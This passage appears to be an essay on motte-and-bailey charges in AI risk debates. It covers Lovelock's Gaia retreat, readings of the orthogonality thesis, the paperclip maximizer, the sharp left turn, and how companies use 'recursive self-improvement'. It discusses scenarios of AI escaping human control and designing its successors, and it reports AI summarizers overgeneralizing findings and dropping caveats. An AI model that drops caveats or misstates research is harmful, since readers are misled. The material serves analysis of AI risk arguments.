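In response, Lovelock came close to accusing Kirchner of weak-manning. *Gaia metaphor unfalsifiable* (Kirchner 1990) quotes him as saying that Kirchner had "publicly burned several imaginary Gaias" while the real one survived. But quotations that Kirchner later collected show that Lovelock had put forward at least one of the bold versions of Gaia himself. In 1982, he and a coauthor wrote that the climate and the chemistry of the Earth's surface stay "at an optimum by and for the biosphere".

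Lovelock eventually retreated, in two stages. Lovelock (1989) described the wording of the early papers as "sometimes poetic, rather than scientific", and wrote of conditions "tolerable" for life. "Tolerable" is much weaker than "optimum", but a reader couldn't tell whether he had given up the optimum or was saying that he had never meant it. In 1995 he restated the original claim, that organisms keep conditions constant and comfortable for themselves, and wrote plainly that "the Gaia hypothesis so stated is wrong".

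An honest retreat can look like a motte-and-bailey for a while, because in both cases someone makes a bold claim, meets criticism and ends up with a safer one. But in an honest retreat the speaker says "I was wrong" instead of "that's all I ever meant", and doesn't return to the bold claim later. The speaker also has to reconsider whatever depended on that claim. A campaigner who stops predicting a total blackout needs a new reason for taking AI off every grid by Christmas. Critics have an interest in telling the two apart, because if they treat every concession as a trick, people will have less reason to concede anything.

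Lovelock could withdraw the claim only for himself. In 2002, the scientist Axel Kleidon wrote that under "the Gaia hypothesis of Lovelock", life regulates the Earth for its own benefit and maintains "habitable, or even optimum conditions". A critic could pair that sentence with Lovelock's from 1995 to show a bold claim and a retreat from it, but the two sentences came from different people.

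## Testing the charge on real cases

People who argue about AI risk often accuse each other of motte-and-baileys, but they rarely write out the competing claims, quote the texts and ask how many people believe each claim. Cooper (2022) did all three in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Cooper's subject was the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is a premise in arguments about AI risk rather than a failure scenario, but it is a good first case because both the charge and the replies to it are unusually detailed.

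### Three readings of the orthogonality thesis

Cooper thought that effective altruists were sliding between three claims:

- Possibility: a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goals, so it will not necessarily be friendly.
- Substantial risk: there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise.
- Independence: intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so aligned AI is extremely unlikely.

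The possibility claim was the motte, and the others were an inner and an outer bailey. Cooper blamed the name for some of the confusion, because people who know some statistics tend to take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

Independence alone doesn't lead to that gloomy conclusion. Suppose developers build 1,000 simple AIs and 1,000 superintelligent ones, and 990 in each group are friendly. You can't infer anything about an AI's goals from its intelligence, so independence holds exactly, yet 99% of the AIs are aligned. To conclude that alignment is extremely unlikely, you also have to assume that the AIs' goals are drawn more or less at random from all possible goals, and that people could live with very few of those. Cooper mentioned this assumption, but someone who hears only the word "orthogonality" could easily miss it.

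### What Bostrom and Armstrong wrote

Bostrom (2012) introduced the term in *The Superintelligent Will* and mostly kept to the possibility claim. His definition includes the words "in principle", and he explains in a footnote that he means logical possibility. He also allowed exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

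Soon afterwards, though, he mentions "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis", which sounds like the outer bailey. He is reassuring readers there that they can still predict what an AI will want, for example by asking what goal its designers had in mind, if they were competent enough to build that goal in. That method would be useless if goals were random, so the phrase looks like loose wording rather than a bold claim.

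Bostrom also wrote that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. This is a claim about which goals are likely, so arguments about what is possible can't support it.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute, defended the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He summarized it as the idea that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other", but wrote that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". For example, an AI that wants to be much less efficient won't remain highly intelligent. He therefore defended a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that is not too complicated and does not refer to their own intelligence. For AIs that people could build, he argued only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint"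 on an agent's possible goals.

Armstrong supported the thesis by arguing that anyone who denies it would have to believe that, for some goal, a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design an efficient AI that pursued that goal. Cooper replied that this argument refutes only people who think some goals are impossible, and that someone can accept that every goal is possible and still expect friendly AI, because developers don't want to die. A reader of Cooper's post, borrowing a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, said that people could in principle give cars any goals, but that this has almost no bearing on the cars they actually build.

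Armstrong had already conceded much of this. He expected a specific team to build the first AIs and to aim for a small subset of the possible goals. He thought the thesis was useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. Cooper found the language of both papers misleading but did not think either author had meant to mislead.

A passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is harder to defend. He wrote that people could build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi, and that this would be technically much easier than building one with human values. He concluded that "absent a special effort" the first superintelligence might have some such goal. In another forum discussion, a critic who had changed careers partly because of the book called this a slide from possibility to probability. A defender replied that Bostrom was making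 two separate points, and that the second depends on how easy simple goals are to build. The defender also thought Bostrom was wrong about how easy they are.

The defender's reading fits the passage better. Bostrom argued openly for the bolder claim, and the critic didn't quote him retreating from it, so his argument isn't a motte-and-bailey even if it fails.

### Two small polls

To find out how many people held the independence reading, Cooper asked in a poll what the thesis implies about intelligence and goals. Of 16 people, 14 (88%) chose the answer that there is no relationship between them or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is theoretically possible, so at most 23% held the independence reading.

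The wording probably explains much of that gap. As someone pointed out to Cooper, "no relationship" can mean that neither thing strictly implies the other, which is the possibility claim. In the second poll, an early commenter called the absence of any statistical relationship "clearly false", which may have discouraged people from choosing it. Cooper eventually guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis held the independence reading, a range so wide that the polls added little information.

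Even a large and careful poll wouldn't establish a motte-and-bailey. It could show that some people believe the bold claim and others the safe one, but not that anyone switches between them.

### The replies

Steven Byrnes, who later tried to rebuild the argument for the sharp left turn without relying on evolution, replied in the comments on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. He regarded the possibility claim as the real thesis, but only "one little ingredient" in the case for worrying about AI. Other ingredients include instrumental convergence, inner alignment failure, and Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimizes for it. Byrnes accepted something like independence between intelligence and goals across all possible intelligent algorithms. But he stressed that programmers don't pick from these algorithms at random, and he thought people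 would answer a poll differently if it asked about the AIs that programmers will actually build.

Byrnes doubted that many people treated the thesis as *the* reason to worry, since he couldn't remember meeting anyone who did. Another reader wrote that, before reading Cooper's post, they had thought the thesis was "the main reason why researchers are concerned". A third, who had discussed the post with Cooper beforehand, had never consciously separated the possibility claim from the claim of a near-zero correlation. The idea of a near-zero correlation had been "rattling around" in this reader's head because "orthogonal" suggests vectors at right angles. Some readers were confused, then, but two examples aren't enough to tell how common the confusion was.

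One critic cited the summary Yudkowsky wrote for Caplan as proof that leading figures made the same mistake. It begins with the orthogonality thesis, adds instrumental convergence and the chance of rapid gains in capability, and concludes that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. The critic objected that this shows only that AI won't necessarily be aligned, not that alignment is unlikely or hard. But the critic hadn't seen the next sentence, which someone else pointed out, where Yudkowsky wrote that "there are further reasons" why the problem might be difficult.

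The critic still didn't see why Yudkowsky would bother to tell Caplan that a misaligned AI is logically possible, since no sane person denies it. Several readers answered that the thesis is useful against a particular objection. People new to the subject often expect a superintelligence to be kind because clever people tend to be nicer. The thesis shows that this isn't guaranteed, though it gives no reason for alarm. Armstrong cited published work that took roughly the newcomers' view, including one piece that began from an argument that every agent must respect the rights of all others to freedom and well-being. Yudkowsky had believed something similar in 1998.

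Cooper showed that the main arguments in the two papers support only the weakest of several readings, and that the claim that AI is almost certain to be hostile needs more support. Cooper also quoted a few writers who seemed to take the strong reading. In *What We Owe the Future*, for example, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a scenario in which a superintelligence's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. These findings are good evidence that the name misleads people, but they don't establish that anyone used a motte-and-bailey, because none of the quotations shows one person making the bold claim, retreating to the safe one and then returning to the bold one.

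Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a related complaint about the word "intelligence". They argued that predictions of a singularity rely on a general kind of intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis uses an instrumental kind, roughly skill at achieving goals. If the two kinds differ, the two premises can't be combined, and if they are the same, at least one premise is false. This is a charge of equivocation, which Shackel distinguished from a motte-and-bailey, and it could be correct even if nobody ever retreated to a weaker claim. A defender could answer by using the instrumental sense throughout, but would then have to show that enough skill at prediction and planning puts a machine beyond human control. Müller and Cannon agree that an instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

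### Sharp left turn, paperclip maximizer and slow takeoff

The four labels need the same test, starting with a strong and a weak reading of each.

| Label | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp left turn | An AI's capabilities will leap ahead in every field at once, alignment techniques will stop working, and people will be unable to step in. | At some point, an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. |
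| Paperclip maximizer | Unless people make a special effort, a superintelligence will probably want something worthless. | A superintelligence could want something worthless. |
| Recursive self-improvement | AIs will design their own successors without human help, and progress will run away. | AI helps people improve AI. |
| Slow takeoff | World output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. | No single AI project will suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. |

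For the sharp left turn, the nearest thing to a shift is between two pieces that Krakovna, Varma and Kumar co-wrote, the breakdown of August 2022 and its sequel. The sequel's definition of the turn drops one requirement and adds another, so it isn't a safer version of the earlier one, and they weren't answering a challenge when they changed it.

Soares made the strong claim, and he did not retreat from it by listing findings that wouldn't count against it. Byrnes said openly that he expected a more gradual transition. Pope attacked the evidence from evolution but did not allege that Soares had changed his claim. These cases show that the label is ambiguous, but not that anyone has used it for a motte-and-bailey.

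The paperclip maximizer is ambiguous in two ways. Its outer and inner lessons are rivals rather than a strong and a weak reading, but the table's two readings do fit the pattern. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, the user lumpenspace makes a similar charge. Lumpenspace writes that the example "does two jobs": it illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, and it "quietly smuggles in" the assumption that an AI would keep a stupid goal no matter how much it reflected on that goal.

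Lumpenspace accepted the first point and argued against the second. An AI that wants paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. A rival that only wants more intelligence has to do neither, so it should tend to win. One reader objected that ants thrive without being clever. Lumpenspace admitted that an AI with a stupid goal might need to win only once, if it could then suppress all its rivals.

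The post doesn't quote anyone who uses the paperclip maximizer for both purposes. In the discussion that followed, a supporter said that people often answer "but orthogonality thesis!" when someone suggests that an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal. A critic found this plausible but advised the supporter to listen for instances and remember one or two. Until someone does, we can say only that this label, too, is ambiguous.

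The same critic suspected the supporter and lumpenspace of using a motte-and-bailey of their own. The safe claim was that very intelligent AIs won't keep dull goals, and the bold one was that a superintelligence would be good even if it didn't share human values. The critic admitted having no example from the supporter, but had one from lumpenspace, who had written that a universe organized around growing intelligence is the only process we know that can create new value. That claim is bold, but to prove the charge, the critic would also have needed to show lumpenspace retreating from it when challenged.

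Although the name "slow takeoff" is misleading, there is no documented motte-and-bailey in its use. The closest thing to an accusation is Yudkowsky's complaint that one of Christiano's phrases was "disingenuous". But Christiano kept the same forecast throughout the argument, and that forecast doesn't quite include the weak reading. He also did not offer and then withdraw the most harmful reading, that there is plenty of time.

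### Recursive self-improvement and the companies

The accusations of 2026 were mostly about recursive self-improvement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made one of the sharpest in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, which he wrote after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* that June. He called Anthropic's essay "to some degree" a "bait and switch". He wrote that Anthropic was trying to terrify people with the prospect of losing control of AI, although it had shown only faster coding under human control.

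A bait and switch in this sense would require Anthropic to use evidence for the weak reading as if it established the strong one. But Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement in the strong sense near the start, wrote that it was not yet here and "not inevitable", and devoted a section to ways it might be wrong. Its main recommendation was that the world have the option to slow or pause AI development. Someone who thinks AIs have only a one in ten chance of building their own successors could sensibly agree with that, so the recommendation doesn't depend on the strong reading being true.

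Marcus was also wrong that the essay was only about coding. Anthropic had given Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents' work goes beyond faster coding but falls well short of an AI that designs its successor.

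Marcus has a better case against the title. *When AI builds itself* is a strong name for an essay whose evidence is mostly about people working faster with AI. But his own use of "recursive self-improvement" is no clearer. He defined it as a useful coding tool that people can leverage, and marked it "achieved". He attributed this definition to the essay, although Anthropic had defined the term quite differently. A reader of both texts could conclude that Anthropic had denied reaching a milestone that Marcus said it had passed.

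David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, made a different accusation. Outlook Business quotes him as telling Anthropic that it warns self-improvement could end humanity and then will "race ahead anyway". His complaint is about Anthropic's conduct, so it would be just as strong if the company had always used the term in one sense. Anthropic's video for investors, which Willison transcribed in November, gives the complaint some support. In June, Anthropic had described self-improving AI as a possible threat to human control, but in November it told investors that approaching the same point would strengthen its advantage over competitors. Both statements use the strong reading of the term, and both could be true.

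Journalists added further versions. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had claimed AI systems "may be on the cusp" of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had written that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", which is vaguer about the date. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) had used "recursive self-improvement" as the technical name for models that keep learning after training. Such a model could learn a customer's filing system without helping to build another AI.

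OpenAI's use of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) comes closer to a shift in meaning. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treated the field as getting closer to systems capable of RSI. By June 2026, the company saw "early signs" of it in existing systems. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) referred to "rapid RSI", "aligned, full RSI" and progress towards RSI, without defining the term.

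The September report describes the weak reading. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents did about three days' work for every day that a person worked. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI disclosed all of this and stated that people still set its research priorities, but someone who read only the name might mistake the intern for a runaway machine.

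On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist used the name for something much stronger. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expected that progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. He called for extreme caution and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. His warning and his forecast both concern a future stage, so he didn't switch between meanings of the term. Fortune (2026) explained the term as AI models building the next generation "with little human intervention", which is close to Pachocki's meaning but not to what the intern does.

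If OpenAI counts as a single speaker, it has used one name for a distant capability, for something already visible and for a stage it doesn't yet know how to reach safely. These uses can be consistent, because early signs of a capability are different from the capability itself. There is also no record of a critic challenging the strong claim and OpenAI answering that it had meant only the weak one. So this label is also a case of ambiguity, but here the ambiguity creates a practical problem. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly, yet it has already reached RSI in the weak sense, and there is no agreed way to measure progress towards the strong sense.

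### The same test for sceptics

A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by refuting the strong reading and then treating the weak one as refuted too. Recall the reader who gave a 5% chance to all AI-run power grids failing together and a 50% chance to at least some of them sharing a fault. If an engineer proves that a total failure is impossible, the chance that some grids share a fault becomes

(0.50 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.47.

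It has fallen by only three percentage points, so an operator who worries about shared faults has almost as much reason to worry as before, although a campaigner whose case depended on the total failure has lost the argument.

In the discussion of *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a LessWrong post, one participant said that a claim in the post "kills the orthogonality thesis stone-dead", because some goals are too complex for a simple mind to represent. A thermostat, for instance, can't want to cure malaria. This refutes the thesis if the thesis covers every pairing of intelligence and goals, but Bostrom had already made an exception for simple minds with complex goals. People care about whether a superintelligence would have good goals, and the objection gives no reason to expect that it would.

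More careful sceptics say how far their objections go. Pope's title claims only that evolution is no evidence for the sharp left turn, so citing it as a refutation of the whole scenario goes further than the title does. Lumpenspace conceded that a superintelligence without a stupid goal might still be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". Cooper didn't try to judge whether AI would be hostile, and thought concern about AI safety made sense as long as there was any uncertainty. One reader still feared that non-experts would conclude that how much they should worry depends on which version of the thesis is true.

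Sceptics also have to choose which version of an argument to answer, and the strongest version may not be the best known. In a discussion of *orthogonality is expensive*, a sceptic told an opponent that the opponent's argument for doom was probably the strongest available, but that the one the sceptic had been answering was "more common in introductory texts". It is reasonable to answer introductory texts, since many people first meet the argument there, but the opponent's argument still needed a separate answer. The sceptic added that their own main objections were about something else.

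## Ways of marking which version is meant

A sceptic can answer the right version of an argument only if its author has made clear which version is meant. Writers do this with version markers, which identify the claim a label stands for in a particular text. The table shows six kinds of marker for "the midnight blackout", the invented name for AI-run power grids failing together.

| Marker | What the writer might put | Revision it suits |
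|---|---|---|
| Numbered claims | "Claim 1: grids will fail together. Claim 1a (optional): there will be no warning." | Splitting |
| Paired qualifier | "I mean the weak midnight blackout, in which some grids share a fault." | Weakening |
| Numerical definition | "A midnight blackout is a failure of at least half of all grids within an hour." | Weakening, since everyone can see the number fall |
| New name, with a note on the old one | "Lost-skills failure (formerly 'midnight blackout')" | Restating |
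| Dated note on the original text | "March 2027: I no longer expect every grid to fail." | Weakening |
| Dropping the term | "Grids that run the same software may fail in the same hour." | Any, and especially a name that many claims share |

### What each marker costs

Numbered claims let a reader accept one part of a scenario and reject another without first deciding whether that counts as believing in the scenario. But readers need the list to understand a statement like "I accept 1 and 3." Krakovna still used the DeepMind group's numbers when she reviewed their breakdown of the sharp left turn more than a year after publishing it. The AI Alignment Forum's definition of the sharp left turn covers only Claims 1 and 2 from that breakdown.

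A grid works better when versions differ by degree. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what a system improves and by how far people remain involved. A system might improve its behaviour in use, its training, the way it judges results, or the research process. An engineer's coding assistant and an AI that designs its successor without human help could both belong under "research process", but at opposite ends of the scale for human involvement. The survey dates from July 2026, so it is too early to tell whether others will adopt the grid.

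Paired qualifiers are short enough for a headline, since "weak" adds only one word, but they show which of two versions is bolder without defining either. Clark's bold version, "maximalist" recursive self-improvement (RSI), is an AI that designs its own successor. A LessWrong post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, uses "easy" for AI researchers that replace human ones and develop other, better AIs, and "hard" for an AI that redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. The post's mild version is therefore close to Clark's bold one, so someone who predicts "only easy RSI" could be predicting what Clark calls maximalist.

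Some economists mark which version they mean with qualifiers that have no descriptive meaning. Cunningham quotes a 2019 paper that distinguishes a "Type I" growth explosion, where growth rates rise without limit but stay finite, from a "Type II" explosion, where output becomes infinite in finite time. The labels don't describe the difference, so readers have to look it up, and many won't bother.

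There is a little evidence that qualifiers spread. Three months after Anthropic wrote of "full" recursive self-improvement, OpenAI wrote of "full RSI" but didn't define it, so OpenAI may have adopted the adjective without Anthropic's meaning.

A numerical threshold is harder to misread, but writers choose different ones. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus defined the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, while Davidson set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30%. An economy growing at 25% would meet only Nordhaus's definition. A precise number can also measure the wrong thing, as critics said of Christiano's test based on world output.

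Definitions of different terms can use the same numbers, though. In April 2025 a group of forecasters defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as an AI that does the job of the best human researcher "but faster", and cheaply enough to run many copies. By December their definition required it to be 30 times faster with 30 times as many agents. Earlier that year, Davidson and Houlden had used the same two figures to define AI that automates AI research.

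Coining a new name has the worst record, since "squiggle maximizer" failed to catch on even with a note explaining the change. In principle, a new name suits a restated claim because readers still associate the old name with the old lesson, but it works only if other people adopt it too.

An author can add a dated note to an old text without anyone else's cooperation. Yudkowsky marked his 1996 article "obsolete", so anyone who opens it learns that he no longer stands behind it. The original wording stays in place, and readers can see what he changed. But only people who open the page see the note, and the author has to be willing to admit the change in public.

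Dropping the term removes the ambiguity but takes more words. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, recommends long literal phrases in place of suggestive terms such as "optimal" and "goal". He quotes an old complaint about programmers who named a program's main loop "understand". The critic wanted them to call it G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood anything. Turner concedes that some of the usual terms are necessary for communication, and recommends the long phrases "at least in your private thoughts". METR's researchers had to make a similar compromise when they stopped using "RSI" as a technical term but kept "recursive self-improvement" in their paper's title.

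### Toner on retiring "AGI"

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 for giving up a much more common term, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Definitions differ on whether AI must match people or exceed them, and on whether it must do so in all tasks, only cognitive tasks, or only economically valuable work.

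Toner argues that the vagueness of "AGI" didn't matter at first. When people coined the term in the early 2000s, AI systems did one thing each, such as filtering spam, and every definition of AGI pointed in roughly the same direction, towards something far more capable. The differences between definitions might never have mattered if AI had improved evenly, because systems would have met them all at about the same time. But AI became very good at some things and stayed poor at others, so today's systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others. As a result, some serious people can announce that AGI has arrived while others put it a decade away.

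Her replacements depend on what the speaker wants the term for. Someone who expects AI to change the world abruptly should name the milestone that would cause the change:

- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people could lead to massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI, which no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips, could dispense with them.
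- Conscious AI should change how people treat it.

Someone who only means that AI has a long way to go can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence" if they want a single word. Toner admits that "superintelligence" is also vague, but thinks it is still far enough from present systems to give a useful direction. She also likes vivid outcomes that are clearly different from a better chatbot, such as a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year.

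A reader liked the post but didn't share her hope for the term "superintelligence". The reader had already seen "weird, bad and misleading definitions" of artificial superintelligence, and suspected that some people were distorting the terms on purpose so they could claim to have achieved it. Sanders and Casar's bill gives the reader some support, since its definition of superintelligence includes AI that only matches people, which is what many mean by AGI.

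By Toner's own reasoning, "superintelligence" will become less useful as AI gets closer to it, so the term is at best a temporary replacement. The milestones should last longer because each describes something people could check, although they could still disagree about how much human help "fully automated" allows. "RSI" may already be losing its usefulness, as "AGI" did. Willison called it OpenAI's "new AGI", and a TechCrunch story was titled *RSI is the new AGI*. The story reported that experts assembled by Georgetown University to study RSI were sharply split in their assessments.

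### Two tests for a dispute about words

Before choosing a marker, it helps to know whether two people disagree about more than a word. Yudkowsky proposed a way to find out in his 2008 post *Taboo Your Words*. The post is named after a party game in which a player has to get a partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using that word or giveaways such as "bat" and "pitch".

In the post, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Yudkowsky forbids them to use the word "sound". Albert then says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry says that nobody has the experience of hearing it. Neither denies the other's new claim. If they start to argue about "vibrations", they can ban that word too and talk about pressure waves, then ban "wave" and write down the equation.

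The same test can reveal disagreement between people who use the same word. Two people may both call Socrates human, although only one expects hemlock to kill him. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would predict artificial intelligence within thirty years and congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they couldn't use the term and had to describe what they expected to see, they might find that their predictions were very different.

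Yudkowsky warned people not to invent a new word to replace the banned one, since it could hide the same confusion, and told them to describe what they expect to observe and how it works. More than a hundred posts and comments link to the essay, including Sotala's piece on motte-and-bailey accusations, so it is well known on LessWrong and its sister forums. Links don't show how often people follow the advice, and Yudkowsky said that it takes more effort than defining one's terms.

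In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers developed a more systematic version, which he called the method of elimination. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he is never behind it. People who know all this can still argue about whether he goes round the squirrel, but they are arguing only about what "go round" means.

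For less obvious cases, Chalmers proposed three steps:

1. Ban the disputed term, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the term that the parties really disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was about the word.

Roughly, a new sentence counts as "part of" the dispute in the second step if reasonable parties who came to agree that it was true would also agree that the original sentence was true, and if they came to agree that it was false, they would also agree that the original was false.

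Chalmers suggests using subscripts when people disagree about what something is. If one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what you want and another says it is the ability to originate your own choices, they can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. These are new words, which Yudkowsky warned against, but each comes with its definition, and nobody will mistake it for the ordinary word.

The method can fail when a language has no other words for the subject. If "good" were a language's only moral term, two people who could not use it might be unable to state a real moral disagreement. This is unlikely to happen with "recursive self-improvement", because English has many other ways to describe machines and research. Philosophers know the method, since Scopus lists 331 citations of Chalmers's paper.

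### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

Suppose that in June 2026 Ruth says recursive self-improvement has begun and Omar says it hasn't. When a friend asks what the term means, Ruth answers "AI speeding up the research that produces better AI", and Omar answers "an AI designing and training its own successor without human help". They agree to stop using the term, along with "self-improving AI" and "AI that builds itself", and to call Ruth's definition RSI₁ and Omar's RSI₂.

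Next, they look for a sentence they disagree about.

| Sentence | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| RSI₁ has begun. | Yes | Yes |
| RSI₂ has begun. | No | No |
| Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. | Yes | Yes |
| People at Anthropic still set the direction of its research. | Yes | Yes |
| By the end of 2028, an AI will train a more capable successor with no human involved. | 60% likely | 10% likely |

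The code figures come from DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI*. Ruth's 60% is Clark's estimate, which he published that May along with a 30% chance for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

Ruth expects an AI to train its successor by 2028, and Omar doesn't. That disagreement is real, but it is separate from their original dispute. Even if one convinced the other about 2028, Omar would still say that recursive self-improvement hadn't begun by June 2026, and Ruth would still say that it had. On that question, they disagree only about what the term means.

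Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, explains that this diagnosis is important because, if it is correct, the right thing to do is to declare the dispute over. Ruth and Omar can do that and turn to the forecast, which they could bet on. For example, Omar could pay Ruth $65 if it comes true, and she could pay him $35 if it doesn't. By her estimate she would gain 0.6 × 65 − 0.4 × 35 = $25 on average, and by his estimate he would gain 0.9 × 35 − 0.1 × 65 = $25. They couldn't have agreed on how to settle a bet about whether "recursive self-improvement" had begun.

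Ruth might object that only RSI₁ is really recursive self-improvement. Chalmers would ask what depends on that once both sides agree about everything else. Studying how engineers use the term would tell them nothing more about AI. Chalmers makes an exception for laws, contracts and promises, so the name would matter if a law banned recursive self-improvement.

Lena, like Ruth, says that recursive self-improvement has begun, but for a different reason. She thinks today's coding agents are the early part of a process that will lead to RSI₂ without any further breakthrough. Omar thinks it will take a breakthrough that nobody has made. If either came to share the other's view of the process, they would also agree about whether it had begun. Their disagreement about the process therefore passes Chalmers's test, and their dispute is substantive even though they use the same words as Ruth and Omar.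 Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it.

### How markers get lost

People who read only a summary may miss even a careful marker. For example, the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, names a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the authors, explained that 2027 was only the modal prediction of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. His median had already moved to 2028, and other authors had later medians.

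The mode of a forecast is the most likely year for the event, and the median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. If a forecaster gives a 15% chance to 2026, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 40% to later years, the mode is 2027 but the median falls in 2028.

When the AI Futures Project published a new model, several news outlets reported that the group had postponed its forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident about 2027, and that the Washington Post compared Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. The delay looks a year longer when measured from his old mode.

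The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians very prominently, and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. One of them later said in a forum discussion that a better title would have been "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which has no date for a reporter to repeat.

"Recursive self-improvement" lost its marker, the word "potential", in much the same way in May 2026. Anthropic had promised to publish information about how AI tools were speeding up its work, and ideas about the implications of "potential" recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted this and then paraphrased it as a promise to tell the public "when the machine starts building itself". The article also called any AI contribution to faster AI research "a process known as recursive self-improvement". About two weeks earlier, a New York Times story that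 Malaysia's Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) had explained the term as models training ever better models until one far surpasses human intelligence. Someone who read both articles could conclude that this runaway process had started between the two.

Some reporters keep the marker. Der Spiegel told its readers that, according to Anthropic, nobody had yet achieved RSI.

AI-written summaries can get an abbreviation's meaning wrong. One summary of TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* expanded "RSI" as "Reasoning-Specific Intelligence" and described a new interest in how well AI reasons, but the original article was about whether AI could direct its own research.

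That is an extreme case, but there is better evidence of a general tendency. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the scientific texts they summarized. The study looked for changes such as turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. When AI models and human experts summarized the same medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies didn't help, and in one analysis it nearly doubled the odds compared with a plain request. The Claude models mostly stayed close to the originals. All ten models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

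People also drop caveats, sometimes before a journalist is involved. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* looked at studies that had found only correlations. When the press release overstated the evidence for a cause, 82% of the related news articles did too. But exaggerated health advice was about as common in the news whether or not the press release contained it.

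Abstracts also matter because many readers and AI tools read nothing else. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study tested only one model and a small set of journals. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. The drop is consistent with AI writing tools removing these words but doesn't prove that they did.

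A marker in a footnote, a foreword or a numbered list is easy to leave out when someone shortens a text. A definition in the same sentence as the label is safer, because anyone who quotes that sentence has to cut the definition deliberately. A writer who wants to keep the old name could put it like this:

> In this article, "recursive self-improvement" means an AI designing and training a more capable successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point by June 2026. Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code, but people still set the direction of its research.
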